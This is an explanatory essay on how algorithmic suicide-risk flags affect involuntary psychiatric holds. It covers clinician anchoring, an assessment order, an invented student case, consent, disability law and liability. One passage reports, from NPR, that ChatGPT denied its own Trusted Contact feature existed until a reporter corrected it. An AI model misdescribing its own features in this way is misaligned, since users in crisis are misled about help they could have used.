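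*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials have used fixed written cases instead of consultations that unfold as the doctor asks questions. A written case already contains the relevant facts, but in a real consultation a doctor misled by a flag may never ask the question that would reveal them, as happened in the teaching case. Written cases may therefore understate the danger, though they may also overstate it, since a real patient can object.

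No published trial appears to have shown a flag to some doctors, hidden it from others and compared whom they detained. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a test of a suicide-risk model in three large US health systems, but its patients are attending behavioral health visits, where the usual next step is a face-to-face assessment rather than detention.

In one study that bears indirectly on this question, more than 8,700 veterans with substance use disorders spent 54% more days in hospital for a psychiatric disorder in the year after clinicians flagged them as suicide risks than in the year before. But clinicians often add such a flag because someone is getting worse, and the study did not separate voluntary from involuntary stays.

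### An order for the assessment

To assess a patient independently, a doctor needs findings that did not come from the flag, because repeating the flag adds no information. She usually cannot avoid knowing that the flag exists, since it may be the reason the patient is there, but she can control when she sees the rating and what she does before then. The following order, which draws on the experiments, the teaching case and the usual detention criteria, assumes that nobody is in immediate physical danger. A patient who is bleeding or has taken an overdose needs treatment first.

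1. Record a first impression before reading the score. A few lines with the time are enough: how the patient looks and speaks, whether he knows where he is, what he says brought him in, and how worried the doctor is. If she later changes her mind, the note will show what changed it.

2. Obtain the flagged words and their context. If the police have handed over only a summary, the doctor should ask for the full conversation and record that she has not seen it. She also needs to confirm that the patient wrote the words.

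3. Rule out medical causes and intoxication. This means checking temperature, pulse, blood pressure, oxygen and blood sugar, examining the body, and testing whether the patient can pay attention. In a review of 1,953 patients admitted to one psychiatric unit, about 3% had a medical disorder that was causing their symptoms, and staff had examined them less thoroughly than patients on medical wards. Someone who threatened suicide while drunk needs a second interview when sober.

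4. Interview the patient privately. A teenager may not mention abuse in front of a parent, and a man may say very little with the officer who brought him standing by the bed. If safety requires a guard, the guard can often stay within sight but out of earshot. The doctor should begin with open questions and bring up the flagged words later, so that the patient's account does not simply follow the alert.

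5. Seek collateral information that does not derive from the flag. A school counselor who says she is "very worried" may have been worried for a month, or only since the alert reached her an hour ago. The doctor can find out by asking what she has seen herself, and when. Three people who have all read the same alert count as one source.

6. Test each detention criterion separately. The doctor writes down the evidence for and against a mental disorder, then does the same for danger or inability to meet basic needs, and asks whether the disorder is causing the danger.

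7. Consider less restrictive options. The patient might stay with a relative, hand over a gun or a supply of pills, see a crisis team the next morning or agree to enter the hospital voluntarily. The doctor needs to find out whether the option is available tonight. An appointment in six weeks does little for someone who is in danger now.

8. Document the reasons for holding or releasing. The note should state which facts decided the matter, what the flag added and what the doctor could not establish. A release deserves as full an explanation as a hold. If release takes three pages to justify and a hold takes one ticked box, a tired doctor has a reason to choose the hold.

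The doctor can look at the score after the interviews and before her final decision. If it surprises her, she should look for the record entry behind it and ask the patient about that entry. If she would detain him only because of the score, and can find no fact that explains it, she has no evidence that he meets the criteria for detention today.

This takes time that a crowded department may not have. A doctor can do some of the steps together, and a nurse or social worker can make the phone calls. But the physical checks and the private interview are hard to shorten without losing the assessment's independence. The physician in the teaching case was also short of time, and the missed infection could have killed his patient.

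### Should the doctor see the score first or last?

The case for showing doctors the flag only after they have made a provisional judgment is that people who commit to a judgment first are less likely to accept a machine's errors. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes research in which this sequence reduced reliance on wrong AI recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports a similar result from its own clinical imaging experiment, which used medical experts, whereas most such studies recruit online volunteers. It also describes mixed results elsewhere. Green and Chen found only a marginal improvement in predictions, and Fogliato and colleagues detected no anchoring.

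Withholding the flag until doctors have written down their own impressions also lets a hospital count how often the flag changed a decision and in which direction. Without those notes, nobody can tell whether a doctor who agreed with the flag reached the same conclusion independently or copied it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against withholding an AI's analysis until doctors have given their own answer. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through written cases, either with a customized version of GPT-4 or with only conventional resources. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, and those without the AI scored 75%. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next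 steps, which matter most for a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

*From Evidence to Decision* notes that experts who decide before seeing AI advice tend to use it less, even when it is more accurate than they are. A psychiatrist who has just written "no acute risk" may be reluctant to admit, after seeing a warning, that she missed something.

How much these objections matter depends on the quality of the advice. The AI in Everett's trial scored close to 90% by itself, well above the unaided physicians, so the physicians usually gained by moving toward its answer. But most people with a suicide-risk flag will not attempt suicide in the period it covers, so a doctor who leans toward detention because of a flag will usually be leaning toward the wrong decision. If flags became as reliable as that AI was on written cases, the argument for showing them early would be much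 stronger.

Delaying the flag also doesn't have to mean hiding facts from the doctor. She should know at once that a patient took an overdose last week or owns a gun, because both affect his safety in the next hour. The risk score or the label "high risk" can wait, because it doesn't give her anything specific to look for. Hospitals would have to change their software to allow this, since in many systems, as in the teaching case, an alert appears before anything else in the record.

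If the software can read the doctor's notes, a doctor who decides first may influence its score. Everett and colleagues found, in a sample of cases, that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's diagnoses. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore keep the doctor's first impression out of the software's calculation.

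### An invented case: a student and a message

The following case is invented. On a Wednesday evening Leah, who is 16, writes to a friend on her school laptop: "I'm done after Friday. You can have my stuff." The school's monitoring software flags the message as an imminent suicide risk. On Thursday morning an officer takes her out of class and drives her to an emergency department with a report that says "student suicidal per school alert."

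The doctor notes that Leah is alert, tearful and angry about being there. She asks the school for the whole conversation, checks Leah for signs of illness or intoxication and talks with her alone. The same message could lead to either decision, depending on what the doctor finds.

| What the doctor checks | Findings that would justify release | Findings that would justify a hold |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Leah is quitting the swim team after Friday's meet and giving away her gear | Leah has been writing about a breakup and says that nobody will miss her |
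| The private interview | She mentions the meet before the doctor brings up the message, and denies wanting to die | She plans to take her grandmother's heart pills on Friday, when the house will be empty |
| Collateral information | Her coach, who has not heard about the alert, says she told him on Monday that she was quitting | Her sister has found the pills hidden in Leah's bag |
| Mental disorder | Her mood, sleep and schoolwork have not changed | She has barely slept or eaten for three weeks and shows other signs of severe depression |
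| Less restrictive options | She does not need one | She refuses voluntary care, and nobody can stay with her before Sunday |

If the doctor has the findings in the last column, she can fully justify the hold in writing without mentioning the software's rating. Although the flag got Leah to the hospital, the reasons to keep her there are the pills, the plan and the depression. If the doctor has the findings in the middle column, she should release Leah, even if the school is still nervous.

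Many real patients would fall in between. Suppose Leah says that she thinks about dying most nights, has no plan and is frightened by the thoughts. Her mother can take the rest of the week off and lock up the medicines, and a clinic can see Leah on Friday morning. The software flagged a real problem, but a hold would be hard to justify because her mother can make the night at home safer. If the doctor could not reach her mother and Leah would not say where she planned to go, a hold might be justified.

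The medical check could show that Leah needs urgent medical treatment before anyone decides about psychiatric care. If she had swallowed a large dose of acetaminophen, a common painkiller, on Wednesday night, she might look well on Thursday while the drug damaged her liver. The doctor should ask her directly whether she took any and order a blood test if there is any doubt.

Finally, suppose the doctor has written a provisional decision to release Leah and then opens the hospital's own risk score, which is high. The record shows an emergency visit for self-harm two years ago that Leah did not mention. The doctor should go back and ask her about it. Leah may explain that she had treatment and has been well since, and her mother may confirm this. Or she may start to cry and describe a plan to harm herself. Either answer is a better basis for the decision than the score, although the score prompted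 the question.

### An algorithm that starts from the clinician's findings

A different kind of algorithm helps doctors organize their own findings. In *Algorithmic Assessments in Deciding on Voluntary, Assisted or Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, Grobler and Van Staden (2022) tested a decision tree with 36 possible decision points, based on South Africa's Mental Health Care Act. The clinician works through whether mental illness prevents the patient from giving informed consent, whether the patient is willing to accept care, and what risks there are to the patient's health, safety, finances or reputation, or of serious harm to anyone.

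The answers lead to one of four results: voluntary care, involuntary care, "assisted" care for a patient who cannot consent but does not refuse, or no psychiatric service. Unlike a flag, the algorithm's result requires someone to assess the patient first.

The test used 135 written cases, 131 of which had enough responses to analyze. Three senior psychiatrists had agreed on the correct result for each case, after rewriting or discarding ambiguous ones. Trainees (277 general physicians and 17 psychiatrists) applied the algorithm 4,052 times. It identified 87% of the cases that called for involuntary care and correctly excluded 89% of the others. Its "involuntary" results were correct 72% of the time.

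The 72% figure comes from a set of cases in which a quarter called for involuntary care. In a department where only 5% of patients called for it, the same error rates would make an involuntary result right only about 29% of the time. The 72% figure also measures agreement with three experts, not whether anyone would have come to harm, so it does not show that the algorithm predicts danger better than a flag does.

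The algorithm did worst with people who needed no psychiatric service. Its users missed 41% of these cases according to the paper's results, or 46% according to its discussion. Participants applied it to such cases 609 times and arrived at involuntary care 134 times (22%). Grobler and Van Staden suggest that clinicians may feel they have to offer something. A flag would probably add to that pressure, because sending the person home would mean disagreeing with a warning.

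Participants also agreed more on the result than on how they reached it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.65 for the legal category and 0.43 for the path through the tree. Two doctors could therefore both write "involuntary" for different reasons, and a patient who wants to challenge the decision needs to know those reasons.

Grobler and Van Staden did not test the algorithm on patients or compare it with doctors working without it. They recommend a randomized trial and describe the algorithm as an aid, not a replacement for good process. The written cases supplied every fact the trainees needed, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to find those facts. If she answers "serious risk of harm" only because of a flag, the decision tree will turn an unchecked flag into a legal category.

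## What becomes of the person's consent and autonomy?

The South African decision tree tests whether mental illness prevents the patient from giving informed consent. An algorithmic flag raises questions about consent much earlier. By the time a doctor asks a flagged man whether he will stay in the hospital, a company may have scanned his messages, an employee may have read them, and the police may have a copy. He may have agreed to some of this without agreeing to hospital care.

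### Monitoring, sharing and hospital care

People can consent to software monitoring what they write or do, to someone passing the results to police or clinicians, and to hospital care. Agreeing to one of these does not mean agreeing to the others. A man with bipolar disorder might want an app to warn him when he sleeps badly but not want his psychiatrist to see the warning. Or he might share every warning with her and still refuse admission.

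For *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 people in six areas of the United Kingdom about a planned system that would predict relapse from phone questionnaires and sensor data. Nearly all thought using it should be optional, and they wanted to choose separately who received its alerts. One feared that services would label people who declined as unwilling to engage, as already happens to patients who refuse antipsychotic drugs.

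Chatbot users and students seldom get such separate choices.

| | Accepting a chatbot's terms of service | Using a school account |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Generally permits the scanning that the company's policies describe, whether or not the user has read them | Often a condition of having the account, so the student has little real choice |
| Sharing with police or clinicians | Permits what the policies describe, which may be as broad as preventing "serious harm" | School rules and state law mostly decide; Tennessee schools must report threats of mass violence whatever the student wants |
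| Hospital care | Settles nothing | Settles nothing |

Someone who clicks "agree" to get help with a spreadsheet is hardly thinking about what she might write in a crisis two years later. A student who needs the school laptop for homework can't easily turn it down. A friend who messages that student from her own phone may have agreed to nothing, though the software reads her messages too.

A company could not obtain consent to hospital care by adding a clause to its terms of service. Valid consent depends on the person understanding a particular proposal at the time, and a new user has no diagnosis, hospital or treatment to consider. A hold can still be lawful even if the person never agreed to share the message that led to it. Police and doctors often act on information that someone would rather have kept private, such as a neighbor's report. Whether they may detain the person depends on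 the detention criteria.

### Reasons for overriding a refusal

People who defend involuntary care usually argue that the patient cannot decide, that the patient will benefit, or that other people are in danger. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (Laureano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 articles from 14 countries and found versions of all three arguments. The review did not assess the articles' quality, so it shows which arguments people make but not which are right. In *The ethics of overriding patient refusals during 5150s*, Quan (2024) examines the arguments from incapacity and clinical benefit as defenses of California's holds, and concludes that neither always works, so overriding a refusal can be unethical and harmful.

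#### Incapacity

Someone who lacks decision-making capacity cannot understand, weigh or communicate a choice about their care. Treating such a person without consent may protect their interests and help them regain the ability to choose. But a risk score does not measure capacity. A woman with a 10% chance of harming herself this year may understand that risk better than anyone because she has lived with it since she was 15, and she may still prefer seeing her own therapist to being held in a locked ward.

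Coleman (2024) points out in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment* that most people with a psychiatric diagnosis retain decision-making capacity. Kimberly Nordstrom, an emergency psychiatrist in Colorado, told Kusterbeck of Relias Media that doctors should presume capacity even in patients with psychosis or mania. Capacity can come and go with symptoms, so a message someone wrote last week is poor evidence of whether they can make a decision tonight.

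Parker (2024), in *On the Ethical Detention of Patients in the Emergency Department*, notes that staff cannot accurately assess capacity when a patient needs treatment within minutes. Eagle and Ryan (2014), in *Potentially incapable patients objecting to treatment*, find a limited justification in Australian law for detaining someone long enough to assess them. The doctor must have good reason to suspect incapacity or mental illness, and must expect harm if the person leaves. A message in which someone describes an overdose and can no longer form sentences might be such a reason, but a high risk score is not when the patient is calmly answering questions.

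Detention criteria often don't require incapacity. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Asking better questions about involuntary psychiatric care* raises the possibility that incapacity is an excuse for decisions that are really about risk and control. That possibility is hard to dismiss when the case for detaining a patient began with a risk estimate and nobody has assessed her capacity.

#### Benefit

Doctors generally may not operate on a capable patient who refuses, however much the operation would help. Some authors in Laureano's review see no reason to treat psychiatric patients differently. If they are right, expected benefit can justify overriding a refusal only when the patient also lacks capacity.

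The evidence of benefit is also thin. Laureano and colleagues describe a lack of controlled trials, and Coleman, criticizing mayors' proposals to commit more people, finds no evidence that commitment helps in the long term. A flag doesn't fill this gap, because it predicts harm but not whether a hospital could prevent it. A doctor who relies on this argument should be able to name the benefit she expects, not just the risk. For one night in the hospital, the benefit might be that "he will be sober by morning and we can talk to him then."

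#### Danger to others

The patient's choice may not be decisive when other people are in danger, since nobody has a right to injure someone else. Still, some authors in Laureano's review would allow coercion only for the patient's benefit, partly because danger to others is hard to predict. Others would allow coercion to protect third parties when the risk is evident.

Prediction also raises a problem of equal treatment. Suppose software estimates that two men each have a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone this month. One has schizophrenia, and the other has a violent temper but no mental disorder. If neither has committed a crime, the police could consider a psychiatric hold only for the man with schizophrenia. Some authors cited in the review ask why dangerousness should justify preventive detention only for people with a mental illness, when people without one commit many violent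 acts.

A defender of the hold might answer that doctors can treat schizophrenia but not a bad temper. That answer is reasonable if treatment would make the first man less dangerous, but it relies on the argument from benefit and needs the same evidence.

### Illness that hides itself

The argument for intervening is strongest when an illness prevents people from seeing that they are ill. Psychiatrists call this anosognosia, and Psychiatric Times' *Ethical Considerations of Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (2024) describes it as a frequent justification for involuntary treatment in schizophrenia. Depression can also distort a decision. Nordstrom gives the example of a patient who is planning suicide and says, without much interest, that treatment "might be OK". A hold could keep such a patient safe until the depression has less influence on what he wants.

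On this view, accepting tonight's refusal might go against what the person wants when well. Swedish psychiatrists interviewed for *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment* gave similar reasons for coercion, such as restoring a patient's ability to make autonomous decisions and respecting the patient's presumed will. They also gave reasons against it, such as its direct harms and the loss of trust.

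Leaving someone alone can be a form of neglect. Chen, Passman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical and Clinical Challenges in Involuntary Hospitalization for First-Break Psychosis*, describe a young woman who came to a New York hospital with a serious heart rhythm problem, grandiose delusions and hallucinations. She did not meet the state's strict criteria for involuntary hospitalization, but the team worried about her safety if they discharged her. Respect for her freedom was a good reason not to detain her, but hardly a reason to stop offering help.

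Software might be especially useful for an illness like this because it could detect a change before the person does. One of Eisner's participants said that "sometimes you're the last one to be aware of your mental health deteriorating", and others thought alerts would help people who live alone. This supports warning people early, while they can still decide what to do, much more than it supports detaining them. Chen's team had met their patient and observed her symptoms, whereas someone who disagrees with a flag has shown only that they disagree with it.

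### The disability convention

Article 14 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities prohibits detention based on disability, and the treaty covers people with mental health conditions. In its *Guidelines on article 14* (2015), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this as banning detention because of an actual or perceived impairment, even when the law also requires danger or a need for care.

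The committee that monitors the treaty relies partly on how governments drafted it. Negotiators discussed whether to prohibit only detention based "solely" or "exclusively" on disability. States opposed the qualifier because it could have allowed detention for disability combined with something else, such as danger to self or others, and they left it out of the final text.

On this reading, California's section 5150, Florida's Baker Act and the English detention powers all conflict with Article 14, because each makes mental disorder part of the test for detention. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would instead apply ordinary criminal law to people who harm others and offer support, including nonmedical support, to people in crisis. It holds that disabled people should be as free as everyone else to take risks and make mistakes. In its view, if a serious effort fails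 to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests.

Many governments disagree with the ban. MDAC's *Right to liberty* describes intense international debate over the issue and cites written comments by Germany and Denmark. Hatt (2017), in *The detention of persons with psychological disabilities*, contrasts the ban with the "qualified approach" of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty. That committee accepts detention when it is necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm. A 2019 report in a database of the German Institute for Human Rights found that most countries still regulate commitment by law, typically requiring a diagnosis and either risk or a need for treatment. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities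 (2022) has kept to its position, again describing institutionalization as detention based on impairment.

The committee's guidelines do not bind courts in the United Kingdom, which has ratified the convention, or in the United States, which has only signed it. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows some detention on grounds of mental disorder, as the *Winterwerp* case shows.

Offers of support may fail at three in the morning, when a man who believes he cannot die is walking toward a highway. A state could partly address this with an emergency rule that applies to everyone, since most people would pull any stranger out of traffic without asking for a diagnosis. It is unclear whether the committee would accept such a rule if the man then spent three days in a psychiatric ward. But the rule would require evidence of an emergency, and a risk score based on diagnoses would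 add very little to that evidence.

### When a denial looks like concealment

A flagged person may find that no answer about suicidal thoughts helps her. If she admits to them, she confirms the flag, and if she denies them, the doctor may conclude that she is hiding them to avoid detention. Some patients do hide things. One of Eisner's participants said it is sometimes best not to tell psychiatrists everything, and clinicians in earlier research expected some patients to play down their symptoms.

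If admitting suicidal thoughts is a sign of danger, denying them can't be one too. Suppose 2,000 people are flagged, and 100 of them (5%) will attempt suicide in the next month. Of those 100, 60 deny having suicidal thoughts. Of the other 1,900, 1,805 (95%) also deny them. The risk among those who deny suicidal thoughts is therefore 60 in 1,865, or about 3%, which is lower than the 5% risk among everyone flagged.

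- Of the 1,865 people who deny suicidal thoughts, 60 will attempt suicide, or 3.2%.
- Of the 135 people who admit them, 40 will attempt suicide, or about 30%.

A denial therefore lowers the risk from 5% to 3.2%, even though most of the people who will attempt suicide denied it. The numbers are invented, but the general result does not depend on them. The 5% is a weighted average of the risk after a denial and the risk after an admission, so if one is above 5%, the other must be below it, and a doctor who would become more worried after either answer has made a mistake.

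The physician may still give a denial little weight, since 3.2% is not much lower than 5%. A specific contradiction can reasonably increase her concern, such as when a man says he has no pills but his sister has just found 60 in his coat. Even then, she should ask him about it. Brett Bolmer's account of a relationship with his case manager sounded like a delusion until a hospital employee found the text messages.

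Patients can be wrong about themselves without lying. A participant in Eisner and colleagues' study imagined having to either persuade the doctor that an alert was mistaken or "face facts that I am getting ill and the computer is right". Records can also help a patient nobody believes. Another participant thought the system might help correct false information that doctors repeated from colleagues, because the data would come directly from the patient. For example, a man could point to a month of daily entries showing steady sleep and good moods, rather than relying only on his word.

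### A fair chance to answer

People cannot respond to a flag they don't know about. The Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Disability and the right to liberty and security of person* gives the example of a young man detained after his parents raised concerns. Nobody tells him why he is in the hospital, though he might guess that his parents were involved. A patient flagged by software may have no idea which of thousands of messages led to the detention.

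The doctor should tell the patient about the flag and where it came from before she decides whether to detain him. After her opening questions, she should show him the exact words that were flagged, with their date, the surrounding conversation and any chatbot replies. If she says only that "some messages were concerning", he has nothing specific to answer.

A person facing detention will find it harder to challenge a risk rating than a message used as evidence. If the company that produces the rating keeps its method secret, as SCHUFA did with the details of its credit scores, the doctor should not use the rating as a reason to detain the person.

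He also needs a listener who has the power to release him, enough time to reply, and sometimes an interpreter or a friend. If he is very frightened, he may need a second chance to reply the next morning. In an emergency these steps can wait until he is physically safe, but they should still happen.

His answer should then go into the record next to the flag. One participant in a study by Eisner and colleagues said they would use monitoring only if mistakes did not stay on their record. The researchers warn that a later clinician may otherwise treat an algorithm's output as fact and give it more weight than the patient's own account. A flag that one doctor rejected could then help justify a hold the following year.

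Formal rights often take effect too late to protect patients in the first days of detention. In 1981, for example, Florida's law gave patients notice, a judicial hearing, a lawyer, access to their records and an independent expert examination, but only before longer involuntary placement. During the first days, the examining doctor may be the only person who can give the patient a real chance to answer.

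### "Voluntary" admission under threat of a hold

Some patients never reach a hearing because they sign themselves in. The leading US case on such signatures is *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990). In December 1981, someone found Darrell Burch wandering along a Florida highway, bruised, bloodied and disoriented. Staff at a mental health center noted that he was hallucinating and believed he was "in heaven". They asked him to sign consent forms, and he did. Three days later, he signed more forms and went to a state hospital as a voluntary patient. He stayed there for about five months without a hearing.

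Burch later sued, alleging that the staff knew or should have known he could not give informed consent. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that his suit could proceed. It reasoned that hospitals can foresee that some people who ask for psychiatric treatment will be unable to consent to it, and that the staff had the power to start the involuntary process, which would have given him a hearing. His willingness to sign was "legally meaningless" if he was incompetent, as he alleged, but if he was competent, the hospital had not deprived him of liberty.

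The Court's narrow ruling did not decide whether Burch had been competent or which safeguards the Constitution requires for voluntary admission. The case did not involve threats, but the Florida statute in force at the time also excluded consent obtained by "force, fraud, deceit, duress, or other form of constraint or coercion". That wording raises a separate question of whether a competent patient's consent is valid when his doctor tells him to sign or face a hold.

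Whether a patient's agreement to admission is valid after a doctor warns him of a hold should depend on whether she could really hold him. If she has examined him, found that he meets the detention criteria and decided to detain him should he try to leave, the warning gives him accurate information, and he may prefer to enter voluntarily. If she has only a flag and an uneventful interview, she has no grounds for a hold. Her warning is then a bluff, and his signature on the admission form hides the fact that nobody could have kept him there. As a precaution, the doctor can write down the evidence for a hold before she mentions one.

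A patient who signs also gives up the hearing that would test the evidence against him, and he may not be able to leave when he likes. Under the Florida law that applied to Burch, a voluntary patient could request discharge at any time, but the hospital then had three days to release him or start involuntary proceedings. A patient who doesn't know this hasn't really understood what he is signing.

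Hospitals also make the opposite mistake of detaining people who would have agreed to stay. Nordstrom told Kusterbeck that clinicians often don't check whether a patient is willing. She had reviewed holds that staff imposed for "ease of transport", and some local ambulance services had refused to carry psychiatric patients without a hold. Psychiatric Times (2023) describes a girl who was ambivalent about being admitted, though her parents wanted it. The receiving hospital insisted on an involuntary hold because she was a minor. A flag could make such demands more common if a hospital assumes that anyone flagged as dangerous must arrive under detention.

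### Does fear of detention keep people quiet?

Fear of detention gives some people a reason to hide their symptoms, but nobody seems to have measured how often flags make them do so. Laureano and colleagues report that several articles warn that involuntary treatment can damage trust and stop people from seeking help. These warnings are plausible, but they are not estimates of how many people stay away.

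In the interviews with people with psychosis, one participant said, "I just don't want to be sectioned again", using the British term for detention under the Mental Health Act. Another worried that an algorithm would give clinicians "ammunition". A third said they would have to be "very bad indeed" before asking the mental health team for help, and wanted someone to check any alert before the team saw it. A fourth said an alert might make them more likely to switch off their phone if they were in a bad mood.

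Participants' past experience of care strongly affected what they expected of the system. One participant had used two mental health teams and expected the system to be useful with one but to lead to hospital with the other. People who trusted their clinicians worried less about false alarms because they expected a phone call in which they could explain. For that reason, several considered a missed relapse worse than a false alarm.

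More participants were willing to share alerts with clinicians than were opposed, and some feared that overworked staff would ignore the alerts. But the system they were discussing did not yet exist, and all of them were already in contact with mental health services. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and people interested in the technology may have been more likely to volunteer. The alerts would also have gone to a health team, and someone who has avoided psychiatrists for years may react very differently to the idea that a chatbot company could call the police.

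OpenAI says it does not report users to the police for suicide risk alone, which may reduce the fear of detention if users know about it. Companies also have a practical reason to reduce this fear, because if the people most afraid of detention learn to avoid certain words, the software will miss them while still flagging people who joke about death.

### Consent in advance

A psychiatric advance directive lets people state, while they have decision-making capacity, what care they want if they later lose that capacity. Eisner and colleagues suggest that people who use relapse prediction could write one that covers alerts. A woman might ask her care team to phone her first, then her sister, and to send the police only if she has taken an overdose or cannot be found. She could also list ordinary things that might trigger an alert, such as sleeping until one in the afternoon on days off.

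A directive gives everyone better evidence than a guess about what the person would want, but in many places it will not prevent a hold. One article in Laureano's review argues that a directive cannot block appropriate commitment, because the state keeps its police power. Psychiatry at the Margins notes that courts and doctors may apply a "best interest" standard to patients without capacity, even if the patient clearly refused a drug while well. The disability committee's rule about will and preferences would give those earlier wishes much more weight.

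A self-binding directive asks others to intervene despite a later refusal. A man with bipolar disorder might ask his doctors to admit him if he stops sleeping and starts giving away his savings, even if he then insists that he has never felt better. His doctor has to assess his capacity when he writes the directive and again when she wants to use it. If he still has capacity then, he can change his mind. An algorithmic flag could alert the doctor that the conditions he described may have arrived, but it can't show that he has lost capacity. Relatives or staff may also pressure people into signing, which would make a directive meant to protect their autonomy another form of coercion.

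#### ChatGPT's trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a much simpler arrangement, in which an adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then review the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. If they also see a possible serious risk, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, without details or transcripts of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

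This is far more meaningful consent to sharing than accepting general terms of service, because the user chooses the recipient, knows roughly what the message will contain and gets a warning first. It is not consent to a police visit or hospital care.

But people can rarely use a choice they don't know about. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never alerted the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor or several other users to the feature. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When Lim asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it. OpenAI said the feature was not yet available in ChatGPT's voice mode, which Lim seems to have been using, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal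 thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

A crisis is a poor time to ask someone to choose a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubted that a prompt from a chatbot would persuade people who had never told anyone about such thoughts, since many believe they are a burden to others.

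The user also can't control what the contact does next. A brief message with no transcript protects privacy, but a frightened friend in another city may have little to go on and call the police. One of Eisner's participants said their mother misunderstood the situation and phoned the care team without speaking to her child first. Three staff soon arrived to section the participant, and the hospital wouldn't let them go until the mother wrote to explain her mistake. Anyone choosing a trusted contact should probably agree with that person in advance on whom to call first.

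## Who answers for a wrongful hold or a missed danger?

A patient whose mother phones a care team by mistake can ask her what she said, but someone held because of an algorithmic flag may have to trace decisions by a software company, a school, the police, a doctor and a hospital. Each of them answers only for its own part, and legal protections often mean that nobody pays for an unjustified hold. Those who saw the flag can face much larger claims if the flagged person goes home and dies or kills someone.

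The table lists the usual claims in the United States, where the details differ by state.

| Party | Decision it controls | Error it can make | Claim it may face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Where to set the cut-off and what the alert shows | Too many false alarms, missed cases, or an undisclosed error rate | Negligence or product liability |
| School | Whether to talk to the student, call a parent or call the police | Sending an officer over a joke, or ignoring a real warning | Negligence; civil rights claims if the school is public |
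| Chatbot or social media company | Whether to dismiss a flag, ban the user or tell the police | Reporting fiction as a plan, or keeping quiet about a real plan | Negligence, product liability or privacy claims |
| Police | Whether to visit, enter or detain | Detaining without evidence of danger, or using too much force | Civil rights claims; false arrest under state law |
| Examining clinician | Whether to hold or release | Copying the flag, or missing a danger the patient revealed | Malpractice or false imprisonment; sometimes civil rights claims |
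| Hospital | Staffing, how alerts appear, and whether custody continues | Leaving no time to examine, or keeping someone after the grounds have gone | Negligence, including that of its employees |

### Software makers and schools

A company that sells a risk model to a hospital can argue that a doctor's decision came between its product and the harm. US courts accept a similar argument about prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has generally met its duty to warn the patient. The argument is weaker if the company kept the model's error rate secret or never measured it, because a doctor can't allow for a weakness she doesn't know about. The argument also applies poorly to school software, because a principal is not a medical expert.

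Gaggle supplies software, and its own reviewers decide which alerts are urgent. Cai (2026), in *Beyond the Classroom*, reports that critics doubt the reliability of these low-paid contractors, who are expected to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer has 12 seconds for each. If no administrator is available, the report can go to the police. A district that accepts this arrangement lets a contractor decide whether an officer visits a student at night.

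Receiving alerts also exposes a school to claims that it did too little. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), friends of a 13-year-old Maryland girl had told school counselors that she intended to kill herself. When the counselors asked her, she denied it, and they did not tell her father. She died in a suicide pact. Maryland's highest court held that counselors who have notice of a student's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide. Not every state recognizes this duty, but where one does, an alert could count as notice. The counselors could have met their duty by phoning her father, so the case does not justify sending an officer first.

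### Police

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. Individual officers can often claim qualified immunity, as several did in the cases on welfare checks and emergency detentions. Cities cannot claim it, but they owe damages only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. A department that tells its officers to bring in everyone a company flags therefore takes a greater legal risk than one whose officer makes a single bad decision.

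Officers who ignore a flag are less likely to be held liable under federal law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence, even after officials have been warned. State law may allow a claim in narrow circumstances, such as when the police promised to protect a particular person.

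### What a patient or family must prove against a doctor

A doctor is negligent if she falls below the accepted standard of care and this causes harm. A wrong prediction is not enough to prove negligence. After a suicide, the family has to show what a competent doctor would have noticed or done, and that this would probably have prevented the death. After a hold, the patient has to show that a competent doctor would not have ordered it. The patient may also claim false imprisonment, which depends on whether the doctor had lawful authority to confine him.

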